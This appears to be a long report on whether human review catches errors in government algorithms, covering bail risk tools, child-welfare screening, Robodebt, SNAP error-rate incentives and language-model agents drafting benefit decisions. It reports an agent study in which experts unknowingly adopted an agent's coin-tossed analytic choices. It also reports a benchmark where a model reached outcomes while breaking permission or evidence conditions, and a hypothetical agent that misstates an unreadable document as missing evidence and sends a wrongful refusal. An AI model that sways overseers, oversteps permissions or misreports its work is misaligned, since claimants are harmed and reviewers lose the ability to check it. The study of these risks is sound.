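Agencies often answer criticism of a tool by saying that a person makes the final decision. New Jersey leaves bail decisions to judges, DWP leaves decisions on advances to officials, and Bristol's council said that analytics never replaced professional judgement. Human review helps only if reviewers reject the tool's wrong outputs more often than its right ones. Accepting almost everything lets the tool's mistakes through, and ignoring the tool removes any benefit from having it.

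### Odd and even case numbers

The best courtroom test of whether human review catches errors ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Only in even-numbered cases did the judge receive the defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores and a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that this was as good as random, because prosecutors could not tell which number a case would get. The judge always had the arresting officer's sworn account, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job or family.

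*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts behind this table, which covers the first 1,891 cases.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
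| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% |

Seeing the recommendation moved the judge slightly towards it in both directions, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

When the tool's recommendation was hidden, the judge still agreed with it in 70% of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give this figure as the rate at which judges who saw the scores followed them. High agreement does not show that officials defer to a tool, because they may have reached the same view on their own. The tool's influence is the difference between the agreement rates with and without the recommendation, here 5.6 percentage points.

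It is harder to tell whether the judge's decisions improved. The judge could mistakenly set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or release someone who went on to offend. Nobody can count the first kind of mistake directly, because nobody knows what those defendants would have done without bail. But random assignment makes the groups with and without the tool similar, so the difference in mistakes between them can be estimated. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, K of whom would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If the judge releases 500 of those K defendants without the tool and 520 with it, the unnecessary cash bails number K − 500 and K − 520. The tool has prevented 20 of them, whatever K is.

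In Imai and colleagues' preliminary data, the judge released the person without cash bail and the person committed no new offence in 52.4% of cases with the recommendation hidden and 53.1% with it shown. That implies a fall in unnecessary bail of 0.7 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences, and no sign that the judge reliably identified the tool's mistakes when overriding it.

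The tool may have affected men and women differently. Among women, 84% were released without cash bail when the recommendation was shown and 79% when it was hidden. Among men, the shares were 72% and 74%. Imai and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive, and they found no substantial effect on racial differences. All these results come from interim data.

The trial does not show that the judge was unnecessary. The PSA's recommendations were worse than the judge's decisions, as noted earlier, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that letting a large language model decide alone would also have been worse. The language model result dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

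### Utah's stricter judges

In Utah, judges were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. The researchers randomly assigned whether the judge could see each defendant's scores.

When the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges who could not see the recommendation released defendants on those terms about 20% of the time. Judges who could see it did so about 28% of the time, so the tool affected their decisions even though they still overruled most of its recommendations for release. Overall, the share of defendants released without cash bail rose from 18% to 24%.

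Based on the published figures, about 16% of all defendants were rearrested within two years when judges could not see the scores, and about 17% when they could. Chance could easily explain that difference. On these numbers, showing judges the PSA let more people go home without paying bail and did little or no harm to public safety, a more favourable result than Wisconsin's. Whether the decisions were better depends on how a court weighs unnecessary bail against new offences, and Imai and colleagues argue that an evaluation should state those weights.

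Other studies also find modest effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with somewhat less incarceration and reoffending, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing a tool's advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, advice made participants more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm. The advice also lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but it affected the two groups unequally when the predicted risk was high.

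### When is an override an improvement?

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to identify low-risk people whom courts could divert from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often declined to follow it. In a rough simulation, if judges had followed every recommendation, they would have imprisoned fewer people and given shorter sentences, with slightly more reoffending, which is broadly what the legislature had wanted.

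Age, marital status and employment all predicted that judges would be more lenient than the tool advised, while being Black predicted longer sentences than it advised. Some of the leniency may have been deliberate, since a judge may think a young person less to blame even if young people reoffend more often. That would be a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing, which accuracy statistics cannot settle. A legitimate reason for the racial pattern is much harder to find.

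The tool's influence in Virginia also declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as evidence against automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. In American courts, at least, judges ignoring the tool seems to be the usual problem.

Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm. In the 2023 version of the study, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose case reports described aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult, while the unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will offend or miss court. An override is therefore likely to help when the reviewer has relevant information that the tool lacks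 and gives it the right weight. Most of these judges apparently gave such information the wrong weight.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny

A technical fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool made call screeners unknowing participants in a natural experiment. The fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

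This is some of the best evidence for human review, because the errors were real and nobody had told the staff to look for them. The screeners could notice a wrong score by comparing it with the caller's account and the family's records. The study would not have revealed an error shared by the score and the records, such as another family's arrests being attached to a parent in the database.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of the county's screening decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points under the tool alone, but was 9 points when workers made the decisions with the tool. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's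 limits.

The result can be consistent with the finding of Rittenhouse and colleagues that the tool reduced racial gaps, because the two studies made different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not, while the other study compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone. Racial gaps may have been smaller when workers used the tool than when either decided alone. However, a smaller gap does not prove that the workers chose the right families, and the tool was never meant to decide alone.

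Staff also need room to disagree with a tool. Zhang and Coston summarise interviews and observations of child-welfare workers, which found that workers' reliance on a tool depended on what they knew about the case, pressure from their organisation, and whether they thought the tool was predicting the right thing.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. According to Green, people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, because they cannot reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, since an agency can point to the reviewer as a safeguard and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

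Before an agency uses a tool, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of review works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The evidence does not support a general promise that human review will catch errors. The Allegheny screeners did catch errors, which suggests that the first claim is too sweeping, but that evidence supports review by people who have their own information and the power to disagree. Studies of judges find little automation bias, but independent judgment does not ensure that errors are caught. A Wisconsin judge who overrides the tool in a quarter of cases, without being reliably right to do so, is not much of a check on it.

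A stronger reply is that removing the reviewer would usually make things worse. MiDAS did the most damage when it issued fraud findings that no examiner had assessed, and examiners later overturned most of them. Green's argument is a reason to doubt that adding a reviewer makes a bad tool acceptable, but not a reason to remove the reviewer.

### Experts who followed a coin toss

Besides giving a score, a language model agent can explain its choice, answer questions and do the work that follows. The most informative study of how experts respond is Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

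Researchers asked 50 people who professionally analyse cause and effect to study data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end an advice programme for farmers. Each worked with Anthropic's coding agent. The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. Before each session, the researchers tossed a coin for each choice and for the final recommendation to decide which option the agent would favour. They told the agent to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

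On the four analytical choices, participants took the agent's side 86% of the time. A person who paid no attention to the agent would have agreed with it half the time by luck. If a share d of choices simply followed the agent and the rest were independent of it, then:

0.86 = d + (1 − d) / 2, and so d = 0.72

The coin toss therefore decided about 72% of the choices. Comparing the bail trials with luck or habit in the same way gives a similar result.

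| | Agreement without influence | Agreement after seeing the advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA, Wisconsin | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Judges and PSA, Utah | 42% | 48% | 6 points |
| Analysts and language model agent | 50% | 86% | 36 points |

Part of this difference probably comes from the task. Judges set bail every day and have firm habits, while the analysts were new to farming and often had no opinion yet. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

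Prior opinions gave participants only limited protection from the agent's influence. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that participants who had already chosen a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7% when it agreed. More experience, education or self-rated skill did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

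The effect on the final recommendation was less direct. The agent's assigned view of whether to expand the programme moved recommendations by 17 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. But the four earlier coin tosses alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. A reviewer who examines only an agent's conclusion may therefore come too late, because earlier choices have already determined it.

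Participants' accounts did not reveal this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An official's signed reasons would likewise be weak evidence that the official had reached an independent view.

The agent was also useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious errors of method or code in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. The group without the agent had only 11 people, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, deferring to the agent may have been sensible, since both options were defensible and nobody made a mistake by following it.

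The study's main limit as evidence about review is that it measured how much the agent swayed people, not whether they would have caught its errors. The researchers had also told the agent to push one side, which a government agency would presumably not do. But an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If thousands of caseworkers used the same model, its ordinary preferences could steer their decisions the same way, even though each decision would look like a separate human judgement.

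### Why a good draft is hard to check

Reviewers of a language model's work face three difficulties at once: the reasons read well, the errors are rare, and there is little time.

A caseworker who sees only a score of 18 has reason to ask what lies behind it, but a page of sensible reasons seems to have answered that question already. The caseworker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the reasons and still miss that the file does not support one of them, or that the draft omits a letter that would change the conclusion. In Zhang and Coston's tests, explanations sometimes did not match the code, which is a reason to check the work as well as the reasons given for it.

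When errors are rare, careful checking feels pointless. Suppose 1% of an agent's drafts contain a serious mistake, and a reviewer catches 60% of these but wrongly objects to 2% of the sound drafts. In 1,000 drafts, the reviewer will correctly object to 6 and miss 4, so four people will receive a wrong decision. The reviewer will also wrongly object to about 20 sound drafts, which wastes colleagues' time. A manager who sees only that 6 of about 26 objections were right may conclude that the reviewer is too fussy.

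The time available for review depends on why the agency bought the agent. A caseworker who has seven hours to approve 60 drafts can spend seven minutes on each. If reading the file properly takes half an hour, the caseworker can check only 14. A full check of every case may take almost as long as doing the work by hand, so an agency that counts on large savings has probably assumed a much lighter check.

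Choosing more skilled reviewers may not solve the problem. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. It also cites an experiment in which a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the agents were much less likely to admit it.

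### Designing the review

Few designs for human review have measured benefits. The most encouraging result comes from the Colorado trial, where child-welfare teams could use the score as they saw fit. Feedback also helped when Lin and colleagues asked people to predict violent rearrest. Most caseworkers never learn how a case turned out, but an agency could send them the results of appeals and audits.

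Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for the expert's view before giving its own, or make the best case for each option, but they have not tested either idea. KIberblick adds that users can write down their own inclination before they consult the agent. For a benefits decision, an official might read the claimant's evidence and record a provisional answer before opening the agent's draft. This takes time, so an agency could reserve it for refusals, debts and accusations, where mistakes do the most harm.

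An agency can also test its reviewers by slipping drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch, while making sure that none of these drafts takes effect. If they caught 30 out of 50, the agency could estimate a detection rate of 60%, give or take about 14 points. Waiting for natural errors would take far longer, since at an error rate of 1% it takes about 5,000 drafts to produce 50. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, including omissions, or the test would mostly measure how well staff spot typing mistakes.

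Error detection alone does not show whether people decide better with the agent than without it. Dane County's method would show this, and it needs little more than case numbers to divide the cases. Staff would see the agent's draft in even-numbered cases and work from the file in odd-numbered ones. Independent examiners would then judge a sample from both groups against the original evidence, without knowing which cases had included a draft.

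## Why did agencies buy tools that did not work, and keep them?

A test like Dane County's costs little, but many agencies had stronger reasons to buy a tool than to find out whether it worked. Most of those reasons were ordinary, such as too few staff or a savings target.

### Reasons to buy

Staff shortages are the most common reason. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that American states are adopting AI partly to reduce caseloads. SAS, a software company that sells to them, mentions their "shrinking workforce" in its marketing. But an agency that lacks the staff to do the work by hand may also lack the staff to test a tool or check its output. Gary Davies, who led Bristol's data project, told Wilding and Burgess that his team had acted for the right reasons but lacked the capacity the work probably needed.

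A savings target makes a tool harder to stop, because a government that has counted on the savings must then find the money elsewhere. Moynihan writes in *Robodebt* that the Australian government aimed to save A$4.77 billion by recovering debts and cutting administrative costs. The government judged the scheme by gross savings, which count a false debt of A$5,000 the same as a real one. Senior officials knew how much ministers wanted the money, and pressure to "just get it done" led them to set concerns aside.

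Michigan's unemployment agency stood to collect up to five times as much if it treated a mistake as fraud. This incentive doesn't prove that officials wrote the rules to raise money, and the agency could not collect everything it demanded. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), more than 1,000 of the people the agency accused of fraud went bankrupt because they could not pay.

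Outside grants let an agency put off deciding whether a tool is worth its cost. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the city's police had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop models to predict who would be involved in shootings. A grant extension called for an evaluation of versions 5 and 6, but nobody evaluated version 5. The police ended the programme within weeks of the grant running out.

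Scandals put agencies under pressure to be seen to act. In 2014 Avon and Somerset Police's chief constable was suspended, its budget was shrinking and an official report had criticised its treatment of some domestic abuse victims. The force's head of performance responded, "We believe predictive analytics is the solution." By 2019 a new chief constable was promising that predictive analytics would drive every part of the force within 12 months. The Dutch tax authority had also set up its anti-fraud team after a scandal, when the public learned of a criminal gang's benefit fraud.

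An official can respond to any of these pressures in good faith. But in Australia, the Robodebt inquiry found that one minister had allowed the cabinet to be misled and another had abused his power to discourage criticism. Most of the other cases look more like optimism and neglect. In Bristol, for example, a better measure of success might have changed managers' minds, but Australian ministers already had warnings, so somebody needed the power to stop them.

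### Why failure stayed hidden

Secrecy is the most familiar explanation, but outsiders can test a secret formula if they have good records of its results. Northpointe kept the weights in COMPAS secret, and DWP withholds the design of its fraud model. ProPublica could still measure COMPAS's errors because it had the scores and could find out what happened to the defendants. Without such records, even a published formula is hard to judge.

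Many agencies lacked those records, or had nothing to compare them with. Kent Police, the first British force to try predictive policing software, cancelled its contract with PredPol after finding it "challenging" to show that the software reduced crime. PredPol's developers had shown that its forecasts in Kent beat those of human analysts, but that result did not show how much crime there would have been without the software.

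Other records were never made or went missing. Elle Pearson, a doctoral researcher who interviewed more than a dozen police and council staff about the work in Avon and Somerset, said that at first nobody could tell her what data they had, where it came from or which system used it. Sometimes a single person built the models. The force says an ethics group reviews each data science project, but a spokesperson said the group had never met because no model had raised potential ethical issues. An agency that looks for problems only after someone has noticed one is likely to miss many of them.

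Agencies also seldom have to publish their errors. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), the US Department of Agriculture's guidance on food assistance, is stricter than most. It tells states to get approval before they use AI and to explain how they will limit bias, monitor accuracy, and audit the technology's actions when someone appeals. But it does not tell them to publish the results, and it lacks the force of law.

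The people harmed often found it hard to complain. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for people whom Michigan falsely accused of fraud, said in States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that benefit claimants have the least access to legal help, and that some have no computer or cannot meet short deadlines. In Australia, people who went online to dispute a debt saw a long legal document with a "Next" button at the bottom. According to Moynihan, clicking it meant admitting the overpayment and agreeing to repay it. Silence also counted as acceptance, so the scheme looked more accurate when people were unable to object.

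Even so, Robodebt's failure soon became known. Compliance officers inside the department raised problems in early 2016, and the Australian Council of Social Service asked the government to suspend the scheme that December. An investigation by the national ombudsman and two Senate inquiries followed, but the scheme continued. Better information would have helped many of the agencies in these cases, but the Australian government already had plenty of information about Robodebt's problems.

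### Food aid and the 6% line

A new financial incentive is influencing which tools American states buy. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, helps about 36 million people pay for food. States decide who qualifies and for how much, while the federal government has historically paid the full cost of the benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law passed in July 2025, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of that cost, depending on how high the rate is.

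The payment error rate is the money states overpay plus the money they underpay, as a share of all benefits. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion in errors, according to USDA (2026). The trade publication Grocery Dive reports that all but 10 states were above 6%. Most of these errors are not fraud. Michigan's health department lists causes such as miscalculated income, late paperwork and typing mistakes.

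There is a good case for the rule, because a state that decides who gets a benefit but pays none of its cost has little financial reason to be careful. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Turman (2026) argues in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* that Congress should not let states with high error rates keep passing the cost of improper benefits to federal taxpayers. Rachidi (2026) argues in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* that the debate has overlooked the low-income households most affected by the errors. Underpaid families have less to spend on food, and overpaid families may have to repay money they have already spent.

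The rate's weakness is that it counts a $100 underpayment to an eligible family as a $100 error, but counts nothing when a state wrongly refuses the family altogether.

Suppose a state pays 400,000 households $100 million a month, including $7 million in overpayments. Errors are concentrated among 40,000 households with irregular earnings, which receive $10 million, including $3 million in overpayments. The state starts demanding more documents from these households. Half of them cannot supply the documents and lose their benefits, although 18,000 of those 20,000 are still entitled to some help.

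| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Households paid | 400,000 | 380,000 |
| Benefits paid each month | $100 million | $95 million |
| Overpayments | $7 million | $5.5 million |
| Payment error rate | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Least the state would owe each month | $5 million | $0 |
| Additional eligible households refused | – | 18,000 |

The state could instead have kept every eligible household and corrected $1.5 million of the overpayments. That would have lowered its error rate to 5.6%, and it would also have owed nothing. The rule rewards both approaches equally, but demanding more documents may be easier than calculating irregular earnings correctly.

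The federal government tracks mistakes in refusing or ending benefits separately, through the case and procedural error rate. In the 2024 fiscal year, this rate was 43.81% nationally, 49.83% in Michigan and 54.99% in Florida, according to USDA's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The rate also counts procedural mistakes, which can include correct refusals that the state handled badly, so it is not a rate of wrongful denial. Still, figures this high are a reason to find out how many refusals were wrong before giving states a financial incentive to refuse more people.

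It is too early to say whether states are responding in this way. Michigan Public's *Over 4 million people are no longer receiving food aid* (2026) reports an estimate that more than 4 million people lost SNAP between July 2025 and April 2026. The same law also tightened eligibility, which explains some of the fall. CBPP, a think tank, opposes the cost-sharing rule. Its *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* argues that the fall is too large for the new limits to explain fully, and that people they did not target are also losing food aid. This would be consistent with states responding to the incentive, but it does not show that the incentive, or any AI tool, caused the losses.

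States are due to start paying in October 2027, but they have had a reason to act for some time because their shares will depend on earlier error rates. MDHHS says Michigan's share will depend on its error rate for the 2026 fiscal year, which has already ended. *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026, leaders of the agriculture committees in both houses of Congress unveiled a bill that would postpone cost-sharing until the 2030 fiscal year. Congress had not yet passed it.

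### What the states have bought

Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with rule-based checks to look for errors and inconsistencies before staff approve a case. It runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that it had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. He called this "a massive improvement" on what a person or team could do in a year.

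Knezek also said that MiCARA had found more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* attributes that sum to all 17,500 reviews, or less than $9 per case. Michigan Public quotes Knezek as linking it to about 1,500 reviews, or roughly $100 per case. Neither figure shows how many of the potential errors were real or how many the staff would have found anyway. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that has no error.

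Knezek told the senators that the tool could target cases likely to contain payment errors, but he also described them as the ones "most likely for fraud". The same confusion of error with fraud made MiDAS so harmful. MiCARA differs from MiDAS because staff remain responsible for every decision and the reviews happen before any money goes out. A false flag could delay or reduce a family's food aid, but it would not create a debt and a penalty years later.

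In July 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch asked the state for its test results, its contracts and any evidence of federal approval for using AI to assess SNAP applications (ACLU of Michigan, *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, 2026). It also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning and how accurate the tool is for applicants with limited English. A well-run agency would already have most of these documents.

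Nevada spent about $1 million on a different product, made by SAS, that scores cases each month by how likely they are to contain an error. Staff then review the riskiest cases, taking into account how much money is at stake. SAS says Nevada's caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months, but it gives no figure for underpayments. The state says the system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027.

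Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce the state's error rate. *Florida Dems press DeSantis administration for details about AI contract for SNAP* (Sexton, 2026) reports that Democrats wanted to know how the state planned to use it. Seven members of Congress called the technology "relatively unproven" in a letter that Blake quotes.

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers, not software, decide who gets benefits. This is a real safeguard if caseworkers have time to check a flag and no reason to prefer a refusal. The cost-sharing rule makes the second condition harder to meet, because a doubtful case can raise the state's error rate only if they approve it.

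Buying a tool can make financial sense for a state even if it doesn't believe the tool works well. According to SAS, Nevada risked a charge of $52 million. At a price of $1 million, the software is worth buying if it improves the state's chance of avoiding that charge by 2 percentage points. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* reports that the state is spending $37.5 million on a wider effort to reduce its error rate, and could otherwise have to pay $300 million. This financial reasoning leaves out the families that an unproven tool might harm.

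A lower error rate also won't prove that a tool worked. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) found that states' shares of SNAP costs will swing considerably from year to year through chance alone. A state could buy software, have a lucky year and conclude that the software was responsible.

Agencies could also judge tools by whether they help people. The Beeck Center's *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* describes how Wisconsin's licensing department used AI to shorten the wait for licences to work in jobs such as nursing. The state issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period. AI may not explain all of that increase, but the department was counting something applicants wanted.

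### What ended the failed tools

No single kind of check ended most of the failed tools.

| Tool | When it stopped | What came before the end |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS's automated fraud findings | 2015 | Staff warned the agency's director |
| Robodebt | 2019 | A court challenge, after years of other warnings |
| Chicago's list | 2019 | The federal grant ran out |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | 2020 | The police inspector general found too little evidence of a benefit |
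| Rotterdam's fraud model | 2021 | Government-backed auditors criticised it |
| Bristol's exploitation models | By 2023 | Staff stopped trusting the results |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | 2023 | The city's own pilot failed |

The table does not include journalists, although much of the public evidence about these tools comes from them. Their investigations in Rotterdam and Bristol appeared two or three years after the models went out of use, so the reporting mainly helped explain those failures. The prospect of exposure may still have made other agencies more careful.

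Courts could stop a government that was determined to continue, but they were slow. According to Moynihan, Australia ended Robodebt only after a federal court ruled against it, and by then the government had unlawfully claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people. In Amsterdam, the results of a pilot led the city to drop Smart Check before putting it into full use. But an internal evaluation works only if officials are willing to act on a bad result, and nothing in the Australian case suggests that ministers would have acted on one.

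Staff can stop a tool by ignoring it, as they did in Bristol, but only if their managers let them. Robodebt's caseworkers had to enforce debts that some of them believed were wrong. Moynihan quotes one who described "doing myself damage" by continuing to work in the system.

Switching off a tool does not remove the scores it has produced. When Chicago abandoned its list, the inspector general advised the police to delete old scores from their databases, tell commanders that the programme had ended, and make sure outside agencies could no longer see the scores.

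## What changes when the tool is a language model agent?

Agencies that are short of staff can now buy software that uses a language model to read a claimant's letter, find the rule that applies and draft a reply, none of which a risk score can do. States are using AI to process unemployment claims, communicate with the public and flag fraud, according to The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net*. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) cites 3,611 uses of AI reported by American federal agencies in 2025, a count that is not limited to language models.

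### From looking up rules to writing rulings

The most cautious systems only find information or draft text. Ohio's unemployment staff use generative AI to search a 470-page policy manual, according to StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026). Maryland has hired Anthropic to supply an assistant that will help residents apply for food aid, health coverage and cash assistance. It will also help caseworkers verify documents and check eligibility. Staff in the programme process more than 150,000 documents a month by hand.

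Police forces use language models to draft reports from body-camera audio. *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024), a randomised trial in New Hampshire, found that such software did not help officers write reports faster. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that the best-known product, Axon's Draft One, did not keep its original draft. Without it, a defence lawyer couldn't tell which words came from the software and which from the officer. California now requires police to keep the first draft and disclose the use of AI.

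Nevada's unemployment agency has gone further, with a tool that recommends a decision. Carson Now reports that the agency was preparing in 2026 to use a Google system on appeals. After a hearing, the system reads the evidence, checks state law and writes a ruling, which a referee must sign. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law and missed some documents. The director says the agency has fixed both problems. The system takes about five minutes to write a ruling, and the referee can take another 10 to 30 to check it. A ruling without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool may save no time on the simplest appeals.

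Systems that act without a person's approval are harder to find. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the Kansas labor department now decides some claims automatically, though the software may not be a language model. More agents are probably coming. *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption* (Levinson, 2026) describes a new playbook for states and cities that want to use them.

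The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Britain's DWP had dropped at least six AI prototypes, including one meant to speed up disability payments. Nevada's unemployment agency gave up a plan to use AI for invoices because it did not deliver the promised benefits. Technology already in use has also drawn complaints. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) cites a congresswoman who said that, according to some employees at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, claims-processing technology there produces incorrect information.

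### A trial on unemployment claims

The best evidence on drafting comes from Colorado, where Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool for one tedious part of processing unemployment claims (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator writes questions to both. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions, and the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to them.

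Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. Quality reviewers then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. The tool saved four seconds per claim on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It made questionnaires slightly longer, at 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, and the reviewers did not prefer them.

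All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful. It would also have looked good in a comparison with past practice. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones staff had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually experienced, or may have taken more care because they were in a trial or had no backlog. An agency that had compared the tool only with its old files would have credited the software with an improvement that people made without it.

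Two results were encouraging. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and their edits improved it, so they deferred less than the analysts in Anthropic's coin-toss experiment. The tool also seemed to help adjudicators whose unaided work was weaker, though this result comes from only two people. Such help could make the quality of a claimant's questionnaire depend less on who wrote it.

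### One claim, five steps

The Colorado tool did one task and stopped. An agent would continue through the claim, and a mistake could travel with it.

Suppose a man quits a warehouse job because of a back injury and applies for unemployment benefits. His state denies them to people who quit, unless they left for medical reasons. He uploads a photo of his doctor's letter.

1. **Read the file.** The photo is blurred and the software can extract no text from it. The agent should report an unreadable document. Its summary instead states that the file contains no medical evidence.
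2. **Query records.** The agent checks the employer's records and correctly finds that he resigned.
3. **Request evidence.** Because the summary mentions no letter, the agent asks him for "any medical evidence" when it should have asked for a clearer photo. He replies that he has already sent it.
4. **Draft a finding.** The draft says that he quit, that the agency asked for medical evidence and that he supplied none. It recommends refusal.
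5. **Send a notice.** The agent sends the refusal and updates his record. The time limit for an appeal starts to run.

Only the first step went wrong. The agent applied the rule correctly to false information. A reviewer who compared the draft with the summary would find that they matched, and would have to open the photo to see the problem. Correcting the error before the last step delays the man's claim by a few days at most. After that step he has to appeal, and anyone who handles his next claim may read that he once failed to provide evidence.

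If each of the five steps is right 98% of the time, and no later step corrects an earlier one, all five are right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). About 96 claims in 1,000 would contain an error. The real error rate could be lower, because a later step can expose a mistake and some mistakes don't affect the result. It could also be higher if some kinds of claim are hard at every step.

An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models as advocates for patients in 47 simulations built from real cases. Each agent had to find out which organisations were responsible for a problem, send them the right information and get it solved. Grading covered the result and whether the agent had permission for what it did, had the necessary evidence and avoided prohibited actions. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of completing the required outcomes, 81.6%, but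 met every condition in only 52.5% of its runs. Two models passed more than 90% of the time when they were given a verified route through the case.

This suggests that agents are much safer when an agency has already set out the procedure than when they have to work it out themselves. But the test did not include human advocates for comparison, and they may also take improper shortcuts.

### Scores and agents compared

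| | Risk score | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | A fixed list of facts | Potentially everything in the file |
| What it produces | A number or band | Summaries, drafts, messages and changes to records |
| Reasons | Weights, if the supplier discloses them | Written reasons, which may cite a page or rule |
| The same case twice | The same score | Possibly a different answer |
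| When it changes | When someone updates the tool | Also when the supplier alters the model |
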